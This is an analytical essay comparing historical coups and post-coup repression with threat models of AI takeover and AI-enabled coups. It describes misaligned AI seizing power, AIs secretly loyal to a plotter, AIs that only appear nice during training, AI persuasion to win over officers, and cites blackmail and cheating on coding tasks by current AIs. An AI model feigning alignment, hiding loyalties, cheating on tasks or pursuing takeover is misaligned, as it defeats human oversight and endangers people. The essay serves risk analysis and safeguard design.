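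In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after. They argue that engineers can test their methods only before this point, but need them to work after it, on the first try. Barnett and colleagues object that there is a large continuum between an agent with no power and one that could easily take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't wipe out humanity. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through this range too, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them.

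Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection with an analogy to unfriendly dragons. They argue that how quickly the dragons grew up wouldn't matter much, because they would all turn on their owners once mature. Barnett and colleagues respond that dragons don't exist, so we have no basis for knowing whether slower growth would make them safer.

The continuum is only partly reassuring, because it includes AIs strong enough to do enormous harm but too weak to be secure. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that one of them might try to exterminate humanity and fail. The survivors would then be far more careful with the next AI, but the attempt could still have killed a great many people. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the book doesn't conclusively settle some questions, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

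The claim that an AI wouldn't need people is also in some tension with the claim that it would fear them. An AI weak enough to fear people may still need their labour, and by the time it needs nobody it may be strong enough to ignore them. Extermination makes the most sense if there is a period when machines can replace human workers but people can still threaten the AI. The reader who raised the problem of weak AIs had this period in mind, since he placed the killing just after the AI had enough robots. Whether such a period would occur, and how long it would last, depends on whether robotics or the AI's own security advances faster.

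### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin gives only an 8 percent chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, partly because societies limit the damage from a disaster until their defences fail, and then the damage rises suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic fairly low, but if they are overwhelmed and drug factories close, deaths can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but massacres can follow if it loses. Levin expects that people will either detect and defeat a hostile superintelligence early or be unable to stop it from killing everyone.

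Coups suggest a problem with the second half of this. After a successful coup, the army usually obeys the new rulers and civilians have little organised protection, yet massacres don't usually follow. When a society's defences collapse, an attacker can kill more people but still needs a reason to do so.

Levin also argues that an AI's power could quickly grow far beyond what it would need to kill everyone. For thousands of years nobody could quickly destroy a city centre, but within a few decades of Hiroshima, people could do it tens of thousands of times over. This too is an argument about ability, and the nuclear powers have had that ability for decades without using it, although they had to fear retaliation and a dominant AI might not.

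His most unusual argument is that a rogue AI might not be rational. When current AIs defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or self-consciously malicious persona. He imagines a future AI running a physics experiment whose results overturn its understanding of the world and drive it to kill everyone, even at great harm and risk to itself. If takeovers went like this, we could predict little about the death toll from an AI's incentives, and neither the comparison with coups nor Soares's argument about dangerous survivors would help much.

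Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by current AIs, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these behaviours are distinctly human, and that Hitler was a real person. If AIs do pick up human motives, human rulers become a better guide to what AIs would do with power, but those rulers include some who carried out mass killings.

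Levin thinks there are few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions of people and then tolerates the rest. The AI would have to care enough about people to choose a less lethal way of disempowering them, but too little to mind billions of deaths as collateral damage. Greenblatt's account suggests how this could happen. An AI with a very slight wish to keep people alive might kill billions of them while its victory was in doubt, because the wish was too weak to justify any extra risk. Once it was secure, the same wish could be enough to spare the survivors, because keeping them alive would take very little of its resources.

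## The view that people using AI are the coup leaders to fear

If an AI could do without human subjects, a person who controlled enough capable AI systems might not need many either. Some researchers treat the history of coups as a warning about people who use AI, because AI could remove much of what held past plotters back.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. They make no claim about how many of these people would want to seize power, and in the scenarios they find most plausible, the culprit starts out with much smaller aims.

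They use "coup" more broadly than Powell and Thyne do, including takeovers by company executives outside the state and self-coups, even slow ones. When Davidson spoke to AXRP, his main example was Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that AI could also strengthen armed uprisings by small groups.

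The AI they have in mind outperforms top human experts at things like strategy, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. They wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond the AI of the time. Many copies could also run at once. By one estimate, the largest AI company will have enough chips by 2030 for about 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second, while estimates for a human brain run from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If AI used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, compared with the roughly 20 million people who work in research and development worldwide.

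### What has held dictators back

The report's argument rests on the historical claim that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers supply the force, officials carry out the policies and workers keep the economy going, so all of them have some power to refuse. During the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, for example, two senior US Justice Department officials left their posts rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. Davidson also mentions a junta in Ghana that gave up power after much of society turned against it.

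Even a president dismantling a democracy from within needs supporters, and Davidson points out that this makes it hard to grab power too brazenly. The president has to offer an ideology or other justification that people can rally behind.

Sufficiently capable AI could remove these limits. Davidson and colleagues expect that a new ruler could defeat a strike by replacing the strikers with AI, and could later replace even the allies who helped with the coup. They think such a concentration of power could lead to atrocities.

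The claim is mainly about who can refuse to help a ruler, and it doesn't show that the ruler would want to kill anyone. But it weakens the argument that mass killing is too risky for a dictator. A ruler with an automated army would have less to fear from the opponents that killing creates, and no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Plotters might not have to automate everything. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, much as a minority of troops can carry out a coup today.

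### Loyalty, secrecy and access

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a country threatened by a rival power rushes to buy military robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Some of the robots will then follow illegal orders that many soldiers would have refused.

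Davidson and colleagues expect a lot of pressure to make such systems obey the law, but they think it will be hard to specify what obeying the law means. Courts and presidents may disagree about what is legal, and a ruler could feed an AI false information about what is happening. But a leader who wants an obedient army today may not want a successor to have one, and some leaders have accepted limits on their own power for the sake of precedent, as George Washington did when he chose not to seek a third term.

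AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. If a company's internal AI systems were secretly loyal to its chief executive, they could build the same loyalty into their successors, eventually including the systems used by the government and the army. The authors don't know whether such loyalties will be easier to hide than to find. Auditors might miss them because the company they were auditing had better AI than they did.

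Even if no government or army used disloyal AI, a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. This depends on how far one project can pull ahead of the others. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. A four-month lead would then mean a gap in capability about as large as the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

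The authors acknowledge some evidence against such concentration but consider it weaker. In one dataset of the most expensive AI models, four groups built all the models from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty groups built the later ones. Catching up has also become cheaper, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year.

The report combines all three dangers in a short story about a scientist who runs a single US government AI project. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he makes every later system secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and the scientist declares himself head of state. Nobody dies in the story, which fits the record of coups, but it ends before he has to govern.

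Davidson puts the risk at about 10 percent over the next 30 years, according to *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar put more weight on gradual ways a small elite could gain control, such as rising inequality and damage to people's ability to understand the world. The history of coups offers little evidence about these gradual routes, for the same reason that it offers little about gradual disempowerment by AI.

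### The parallel with AI takeover

Davidson thinks that AI-enabled coups and AI takeover would happen in much the same way, and describes both in three steps:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

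The big difference between AI takeover and a coup by people using AI is the effect of alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Alignment would help prevent AI takeover, but progress on it could make a coup easier, because a plotter also needs an AI that does what it is told. Secret loyalties resemble the hidden goals that people worry about in misaligned AI, except that someone put them there on purpose.

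The two threats can also merge. A plotter might unknowingly use a misaligned AI, which could help with the coup and later take power for itself.

AI-enabled coups fit the historical record better than AI takeover does, at least at first. A president or general already has a place in the state, and after seizing one country would still have to deal with foreign governments that could impose sanctions. Foreign pressure might not restrain coup leaders for long, though. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the leaders of a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually gain control over the rest of the world and use AI to keep it indefinitely.

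Davidson considers AI-enabled coups about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected. He thinks they would deserve attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One reader objected that, on this assumption, a human takeover might be preferable to none. If it destroyed 10 percent of the future's value but ruled out an AI takeover, which would destroy all of it, a human takeover would be the better outcome whenever the chance of an AI takeover was otherwise above 10 percent.

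The reply was that the two risks are connected. Someone who asks an AI to seize a country would struggle to find people to supervise it, because most would oppose the plan, so a misaligned AI would have an excellent opportunity to seize power for itself. If the AI handed power to the plotter instead, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was already unlikely. Successful human takeovers would therefore mostly happen where nobody would otherwise have taken over.

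This is a good answer, but a handover of power wouldn't prove much, because a misaligned AI might leave a human in charge for a while if it found a figurehead useful.

### Whether a human takeover would be worse

Davidson has also argued that a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover. He posted the argument as rough notes in January 2025, and Forethought, the research group where he works, published a revised version as *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*.

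Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, and everyday life still does. Developers can watch an AI much more closely during training and reward it for behaving well. He finds current AIs kinder and more honest than most people, and he expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

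But a random person wouldn't seize the world, and neither would a random AI. We should instead compare the people who would with the AIs that would, and this could reverse the result. We know roughly how much people's values vary, but an AI's values could be almost anything.

An example with invented numbers shows how the reversal works. Suppose we score values so that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a bell curve and everyone below −2 seizes power, about 2 percent of people and 7 percent of AIs will do so. The people who seize power will average about −2.4, and the AIs about −2.9. So the AIs that take over have worse values on average than the people who do, even though AIs as a whole have better values on average than people.

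Davidson then qualifies this view, saying that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would show that training had failed to make the AI cooperative, but would be weaker evidence that the AI's other values were bad.

Suppose the same shares of people and AIs in the example seize power, but because they have little respect for rules. If respect for rules correlates at only 0.3 with the score for values, the AIs that take over have an average values score of about −0.2, and the people about −0.7. With these numbers, the AIs' average is higher whenever the correlation is below about two-thirds.

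Davidson expects a strong connection between bad values and seizing power in people. He thinks those who would seize power are likely to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a willingness to manipulate others. They might also be sadistic or want revenge, which he considers less likely in an AI. He allows that a dictator who already had complete power and enormous wealth would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone. Overall, he leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

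In the original version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson wrote that AIs only ever get rewards for being nice and helpful. Davidson's revision limits this claim to one stage of training and says the rewards are for *appearing* nice and helpful. An AI that was only pretending would earn the same rewards, so we might not be able to tell from training which kind of AI we had.

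Several replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong make this point. One commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave perfectly until it had a chance to take over, whatever its goals were. Another, evhub, thought Davidson was right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it's hard. Evhub expected alignment to get harder as developers relied more on rewarding AIs for results. Davidson partly accepts this. He says that training on automatically graded tasks may teach AIs to be productive rather than kind, and that such AIs might waste large parts of the future.

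The exchange most relevant to coups began when a commenter objected that an AI takeover was much more likely to cause human extinction. The commenter's reasoning was that almost no competent person wants everyone dead, whereas a misaligned AI's goals could easily lead to that.

Another commenter answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Most conquerors had practical reasons to get along with at least some people, and even Hitler needed others to cooperate while he pursued genocide. The commenter found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI.

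The first commenter didn't dispute that practical needs had restrained conquerors, but thought that people would still want other people around. Someone might want to be loved or want everyone to cower, and imitation people wouldn't satisfy either wish. The reply was that AIs could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans, so an uncaring dictator might come to prefer them.

Neither of them can settle this, since it depends on the tastes of a person who may never exist. The wish for human company gives a dictator a reason to spare people, and an AI might lack that reason. But it's a weak safeguard for most of humanity, because a dictator would need far fewer than eight billion people for company or applause.

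The takeover that kills more people also wouldn't necessarily be the worse one. A human dictator might keep nearly everyone alive and torture many of them. The commenter who worried about extinction thought survival would still matter enormously, because people under a terrible ruler might one day have a better one.

### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and to let independent auditors search for secret loyalties. They also want security strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering with its models. They say developers should share their most capable systems with several independent groups, but keep dangerous military abilities restricted and overseen by several government bodies. In their view, governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure no single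 person commands enough of it to stage a coup. More tentatively, they suggest fitting fully autonomous weapons with an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement and banning them from firing on a country's own citizens. Hadshar told Qureshi that she is also enthusiastic about giving several branches of government access to the best AI.

Many of these measures would also make an AI takeover harder. An audit, for example, might catch a hidden goal whether or not a person put it there. The two aims conflict over whether to merge the leading AI projects into one. A merger could reduce the pressure to race and make it harder for an AI to escape, but it would leave the government and army dependent on a single supplier. The paper advises against merging unless other risks make it necessary.

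The obvious weakness is that the people these rules are meant to restrain may be able to remove them. The authors admit this but hope that some leaders will never consider a coup if no easy opportunity comes up. One reader worried, more cynically, that politicians who took the danger seriously might respond by putting their own allies in charge of the AI companies.

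## Seizing power: how coups succeed and how many people they kill

Coup plotters rarely control enough troops to defeat the rest of the army, so they usually win by persuading it not to fight. Killing a leader whom others would rally around may help, and so may frightening undecided officers. But killing large numbers of people would gain them very little.

### How a coup unfolds

A coup starts when a small group of insiders agrees to act and has to decide whom else it can safely approach. The plotters then move against the leader and the places from which the leader could organise a defence, such as the palace, army headquarters and broadcasting stations. Next they announce that they have taken power. The outcome then depends mostly on whether the military units that have joined neither side go along.

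The strategist Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, written in the late 1960s, focuses on how coups are planned and carried out. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) describes this view as treating a coup like a battle, which the more competent side tends to win through secrecy, speed, good intelligence and tactical skill. But Luttwak didn't think plotters could survive a long fight. In a passage quoted in Middle East Transparent's *Military coup attempt failed to control information*, he warned that any delay would expose their "essential weakness", because people would work out what they stood for and opponents would join forces against them.

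Some scholars have compared coups to battles, and others to elections in which each side tries to convince undecided officers that its cause is right. The political scientist Naunihal Singh rejects both comparisons in his 2014 book *Seizing Power*. He objects to the comparison with battles because both sides in a coup belong to the same country and want to rule it, so neither wants to ruin it in a civil war. They are often reluctant to use much force, and the losers usually surrender or flee.

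### Coups as coordination games

Singh interviewed many officers who had taken part in coups in Ghana, on one side or the other. Most said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

He therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, which he defines as a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted by Good Authority, a political science site). Each officer's choice then depends on what he expects the others to do. The others' choices are hard to predict, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how dangerous it is to choose the wrong side.

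Suppose an officer gains 1 by backing plotters who win, loses 3 by backing plotters who fail, and gets 0 by waiting. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, joining it is worth

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

This is above zero only if *p* is more than 75 percent. Suppose every uncommitted officer faces the same choice and thinks the coup has a 70 percent chance of succeeding. Nobody joins, and the coup probably fails. If a broadcast raises their estimate to 80 percent, they all join and the coup probably succeeds, even though the plotters have no more tanks than before and nobody has fired a shot.

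Threats can also change the result. If successful plotters would punish officers who had waited, with a loss of 1 for each, waiting would be worth −*p*, and an officer would join once *p* rose above 60 percent. If the government threatened to execute rebels, so that an officer who backed a failed coup would lose 9 instead of 3, an officer who could otherwise wait safely would need to be more than 90 percent sure the coup would succeed before joining. Neither side has to kill many people for its threats to work, though it may have to kill a few to make them believable.

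Violence can also lower *p* by making the plotters look desperate. Singh told the radio programme On the Media that the strongest plotters carry out quick, orderly and almost silent coups, while weak ones use force to compensate.

This is why Singh puts so much weight on broadcasts. In his view, success depends on whether officers believe that most of the army has already joined, which may become true because they believe it. He calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook, and thinks plotters who explain their grievances on air are wasting their time. A broadcast works well because everyone hears it at once and knows that others have heard it too. He thinks Twitter is less useful for this because it spreads information privately.

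Governments can use the same method. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey them and cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

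Coups also succeed more often when senior officers lead them. Singh found that almost 70 percent of coups led from the top of the army succeeded, compared with just over 40 percent of those led by middle-ranking officers and under 30 percent of those led from the bottom, according to *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup*. He explains that generals have the connections to control what other officers hear.

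### When killing a leader matters

Orbach, a historian, accepts most of this account but thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology and civilians. He also points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that Singh's data start in 1950, which leaves out the coups Orbach knows best.

In Germany in July 1944, both the officers who tried to overthrow Hitler and those who opposed them believed a coup couldn't work while he was alive, because ordinary soldiers admired him too much. The plotters told other officers that the whole army had joined them, but this no longer sounded credible once it became clear that Hitler had survived their bomb.

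In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers assassinated several political and military leaders and occupied much of the city centre. Some senior officers seemed ready to support them until the emperor ordered the army to put the coup down. Most Japanese officers considered his authority divine, so the rebels lost any chance of winning over the rest of the army. Even then the army took three days to defeat them, because its generals wanted to avoid a battle in central Tokyo.

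Killing Hitler alone might have been enough for the German coup to succeed, because loyalty to him held the regime together. The Japanese plotters killed several people but failed because the emperor, whom they claimed to serve and whose opinion mattered most, opposed them. Neither group would have gained anything by killing civilians.

### Portugal in 1974 and Turkey in 2016

On 25 April 1974, a group of mostly captains and majors overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in a single day. They used songs on the radio to signal their units to move, and soon occupied a Lisbon radio station and began broadcasting announcements. Some of the troops the government sent against them refused to fire. The prime minister, Marcelo Caetano, took refuge in a barracks and surrendered that evening. Crowds filled the streets despite appeals to stay at home, and people put carnations in the soldiers' rifles. The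 secret police fired on a crowd outside their headquarters and killed four people, nearly all of the day's dead.

In Singh's data, coups by officers of that rank fail more often than they succeed. But most Portuguese soldiers didn't want to fight for the government, and within hours they could see that other soldiers didn't want to either.

The plotters of Turkey's July 2016 coup attempt lost the advantage of surprise before they started. Al-Monitor (2016) reported that Turkey's intelligence agency had heard about a possible coup and alerted the army's leaders, so the plotters began six hours earlier than planned. A junior officer then killed one of the leading plotters, Brigadier General Semih Terzi, which demoralised the others. They also failed to arrest the president or the prime minister, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes as the most basic step in a coup.

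The plotters took over a television station but had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. Singh thinks this hurt them, because other officers know that a general who shows his face is staking his life on success. President Erdoğan appeared on another channel by video call and asked his supporters to go into the streets. Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup.

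During Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, the air force attacked targets in Ankara. *Turkish Coup Plotters Lost the Battle of Perception* (Beckhusen, 2016) gives an early count of at least 265 dead. Singh recalled that Turkey's earlier coups were bloodless, except for one in 1960 that he believed killed three people.

This doesn't show that bloodshed made the Turkish coup fail. The plotters were in trouble from the beginning and probably used more force because they were losing. Orbach concludes from the coup that a single broadcast no longer does much to decide the outcome in a country with many television channels and the internet. He also thinks the Turkish case should make Singh reconsider his claim that street protests don't stop coups.

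### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts and the Americas had 145, while Europe had only 12. Coups were most common in the mid-1960s, and 12 succeeded in 1963 alone. Attempts later became much rarer but succeeded more often, and 12 of the 18 between 2003 and 2010 did so.

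Later versions of the data haven't changed the overall rate much. By 2024 the list included 245 successes, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, out of roughly 490 attempts.

Other researchers get somewhat different results because they define coups and success differently. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) compares six datasets, in which 40 to 51 percent of attempts succeed. The lowest rate comes from a dataset that counts a coup as successful only if the new ruler holds power for at least a month, whereas Powell and Thyne require only a week. All of these rates leave out plots that never became open attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 281 such conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026, alongside 472 successful coups and 408 failed ones. The true number of conspiracies must be higher, since some plotters presumably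 gave up undetected.

Coups still happen. An elite army unit in Madagascar removed President Andry Rajoelina in October 2025 (Intelpoint, *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa*). Powell and Thyne have provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their coup dataset, and they expect to revise the whole dataset substantially.

In Niger, young soldiers took officers hostage at an air base in the capital, Niamey, and fired on other sites. State television went off the air for just over an hour, but the presidential guard drove the rebels back from the palace (Ehigiator, 2026, *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*). Russian forces helped the guard retake the base. AP (2026) reported that more troops were meanwhile heading for the capital, and that an analyst couldn't tell which side they were coming to support. Dozens of soldiers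 died or were arrested. Many of the rebels were angry about the army's fight against militants, so this may have been a mutiny rather than a coup attempt.

### How many people die

*Will there be blood?* (De Bruin 2019), the best worldwide study of deaths during coups, collected figures for 377 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Just under half of them killed at least one person, which only barely fits Powell and Thyne's remark that most attempts are bloodless.

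De Bruin found that coups led by senior officers were less bloody than those led by junior officers or enlisted men, and that coups against military regimes were less violent than those against civilian dictators. She suggests that military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed and are more sensitive to the consequences of using force to stop it. They also tend to fare better after losing power than other dictators do, so they have less reason to cling to it. De Bruin also found that coups were no bloodier when rulers had set up rival armed forces to protect themselves against the regular army.

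The share of coups without deaths doesn't tell us how bad the others were. Marshall, in *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004*, gives deaths for individual coups. The list contains 206 successful or failed attempts, and 155 of them have a figure:

| Deaths | Attempts | Share of attempts with a figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 51% |
| 1–9 | 31 | 20% |
| 10–99 | 30 | 19% |
| 100–999 | 11 | 7% |
| 1,000 or more | 4 | 3% |

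Another 18 attempts killed an unknown number of people. Marshall doesn't know whether anyone died in the remaining 33, so between 38 and 54 percent of all the attempts killed nobody.

The median death toll in the table is zero, but the average is about 1,080. Nearly all of the difference comes from a failed coup in Burundi in October 1993, in which soldiers killed President Melchior Ndadaye. Marshall lists 150,000 deaths for that coup, about 90 percent of the total for all 155 attempts. Without it, the average falls to about 112. Most of the people counted in Burundi died in ethnic massacres that the coup set off but that the plotters didn't need in order to take power.

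Some of the other high death tolls come from events that were hardly coups. Marshall lists 5,000 deaths for Chad in 1990, when Idriss Déby's rebel army drove out the president at the end of a civil war. Powell and Thyne's definition would exclude a rebel victory like this.

The figures also cover more than deaths in the fighting. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016), the codebook for a later, worldwide version of the data, includes people who died as a direct result of the coup, such as ousted leaders or plotters whom the winners executed. But it doesn't count everyone a new regime kills over the following years, so a dictatorship as deadly as Chile's can begin with a coup that kills far fewer people.

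The African list offers no evidence that killing helps plotters. They succeeded in 42 percent of the attempts without deaths and 29 percent of those with deaths. But this doesn't prove that killing hurts their chances. A government that defeats a bloodless coup may execute the plotters, and the attempt then counts as a failure with deaths. Plotters who meet resistance are also more likely to shoot people and to lose. And death figures are missing for about a third of the successful coups, compared with a fifth of the failures.

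A better test would compare plotters who were equally strong but differed in how willing they were to kill, but nobody has data like that. The best evidence that plotters don't need to kill many people is that so many have taken power without doing so.

### What an AI would have in common with coup plotters

If an AI needed human soldiers and officials to obey it, it would have a strong reason to look like the certain winner, and it might be unusually good at doing so. Davidson and colleagues list persuasion and hacking among the advanced AI abilities that could help someone stage a coup, and both could affect what officers believed about each other. Violence could make the AI look weak, as it does for human plotters.

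Albrecht and colleagues classify officers by whether they already belong to the political elite, rather than by formal rank, and find that coups by insiders are much more likely to succeed. This suggests that an AI that governments already trusted to run armies or ministries might take power more easily, and with less bloodshed, than one that had to break in from outside.

But an AI with enough robots of its own wouldn't need undecided officers to join it. The takeover would be much more like a battle, and the coordination account is little help in estimating how many people die in battles. Human soldiers would still have to decide whether to keep fighting, so the AI might try to convince them that resistance was hopeless. It could also kill them, which plotters usually can't do to the rest of their own army.

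People might also be less willing to surrender to an AI than to a general. The losers in a coup often give up because they expect to survive and go on living in the same country. De Bruin argues that coups against military rulers are milder because those rulers can judge the odds and have less to fear from losing. People facing a hostile AI would probably have neither advantage, since they would know little about its strength and nothing about how it had treated those it defeated. They might resist much less if the AI could convincingly promise them safety.

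An AI takeover of the world would also be larger than a coup, which is a struggle over one government. Plotters can sometimes win that struggle in a morning by seizing a few places in the capital, but the world has no capital to seize. An AI would need many armies to give way, including several with nuclear weapons, and foreign forces could intervene wherever it hadn't yet won, as the Russians did in Niger.

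Burundi had roughly six million people in 1993, so even the deadliest entry on Marshall's list killed about 2.5 percent of the population. Greenblatt's figure of 25 percent for an AI takeover itself is ten times as high, so almost all of it must come from his adjustments for AI. We can't determine from the record of coups how large those adjustments should be.

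## Keeping power: surveillance, loyal appointees and selective repression

A coup can be over in a day, but the plotters then have to govern through officials, judges and soldiers who mostly had no part in it. Some of them preferred the old government, and some may be planning a coup of their own. New rulers respond mostly by rewriting laws and replacing people. They also arrest, torture and kill, and how much they do so depends partly on how well they can tell who opposes them.

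### The usual measures

A new regime often begins with an emergency decree that lets it hold people without trial. It arrests the opponents it can name, sometimes from lists the police already had, and closes parliament, opposition parties and critical newspapers. Censorship makes it hard for people who dislike the regime to tell how many others would join them against it, which is also why a confident broadcast helps plotters. Over the following months, the rulers dismiss officials they distrust, appoint loyal ones and build up a secret police force.

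Hitler did much of this by legal means. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor of Germany in January 1933, so he didn't need a coup. After an arsonist burned the parliament building in February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the police used existing lists to arrest thousands of Communists. In March, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws on its own. An April law let the government dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents from the civil service, but most officials stayed and worked for the new regime.

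In the main purge, in the summer of 1934, SS men acting on Hitler's orders killed the leaders of the Nazi party's paramilitary force and some of his old enemies. At least 85 people died, in a country of about 65 million. When President Hindenburg died that August, Hitler took over his powers, and soldiers swore an oath to Hitler personally. The Nazis killed millions of people later, after Hitler had secured power.

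The people who helped a ruler take power in a coup often command troops he needs, but they have also shown that they can overthrow a government. He can dismiss them, kill them or put them on trial. *Strategies of Repression*, which looks at sub-Saharan Africa after independence, argues that a trial reveals the ruler has rivals but lets him present them as threats to national security.

Favoring loyal subordinates can also lead a ruler to make worse decisions. According to the theory in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression protects him for now but raises the stakes for him later, so he puts more weight on loyalty than on competence. An AI that filled important posts with copies of itself might avoid this problem, since each copy would be as capable as the original and would probably have very similar aims.

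### Chile after the coup

Chile's military rulers took most of these steps within weeks. The National Commission on Truth and Reconciliation, which investigated the dictatorship's killings after democracy returned, describes these measures in detail. On 11 September 1973, the day of the coup, the junta declared a state of siege. The next day it made nearly all government jobs temporary, and it soon gave itself the power to dismiss people from them at will. On 19 September it removed the country's mayors and town councillors, and it later appointed mayors it trusted completely. It dissolved Congress, banned Marxist parties, suspended the others and censored the press. It cancelled the electoral rolls, which an official then burned. In less than four months it issued almost 250 decree laws, about as many as Chile had passed in the whole previous year.

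The junta left the courts open, but they posed little threat to it. Most Supreme Court judges sympathised with the new regime. When people asked the court to rule that decrees restricting their freedom were unconstitutional, the junta announced that all the decrees it had issued so far amended the constitution wherever they conflicted with it.

The junta also had a lot of willing help, so it could fill much of the state with people who wanted the jobs. Many Chileans supported the coup or just wanted an end to the upheaval that came before it. The right-wing National Party treated its suspension as permanent and ceased to exist, and many of its leading figures became ministers, diplomats or advisers. A group of economists who had prepared a plan before the coup took over important economic posts.

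General Augusto Pinochet, the head of the army, then took power from the rest of the junta. For the first three weeks its members openly discussed rotating the presidency, but they dropped the idea. By the end of 1974 Pinochet was president and army commander, and no law could pass without him.

The secret police grew out of a group of army majors and colonels who began working together at the Military Academy on the day of the coup. In June 1974 they formally became the National Intelligence Directorate, or DINA, which nominally answered to the junta but in practice to Pinochet. Its main aim was to destroy what it regarded as the extreme left, above all the Revolutionary Left Movement (MIR), which had wanted to take power through an armed uprising. DINA identified the MIR's leaders and the members it considered most dangerous, tracked them down and killed them.

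The DINA shifted its main target from one party to another. According to the commission's report (Spanish text hosted by Archivo Chile), the intelligence services mainly targeted the MIR in 1974. In 1975 large numbers of MIR members and Socialists disappeared, and from the end of that year most of the disappeared were Communists. The violence was selective, because the agents chose individuals. But membership in the Communist Party was weak evidence that someone was dangerous, since the party had been legal until October 1973 and had rejected armed struggle before the coup.

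The DINA also intimidated the rest of the army. Many officers objected to its methods, some in writing. The DINA cut short the careers of officers it called "soft", and some lost their commands.

Repression in the first months was much less selective. According to *Chile torture disclosure*, a news report on a later commission's findings, the regime tortured more than 18,000 people in the four months after the coup. Soldiers and police detained people indiscriminately, and most of the victims were innocent civilians. From January 1974 to August 1977, after the DINA and other secret agencies had taken over, the regime tortured another 5,266 people. The monthly average fell from about 4,500 to about 120.

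Poor information may explain part of this. Before the coup, paramilitary groups had boasted about their numbers, weapons and training. The armed forces couldn't check these claims and assumed they were true, so they spent months preparing to fight armies that didn't exist. Later, the DINA had a much clearer idea of whom it was looking for. The regime may also have run out of people it wanted to interrogate.

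But better information didn't make the repression less deadly at first. Most of the disappearances took place between 1974 and August 1977 as part of a coordinated government strategy, according to *Truth Commission* (1990), a summary by the United States Institute of Peace.

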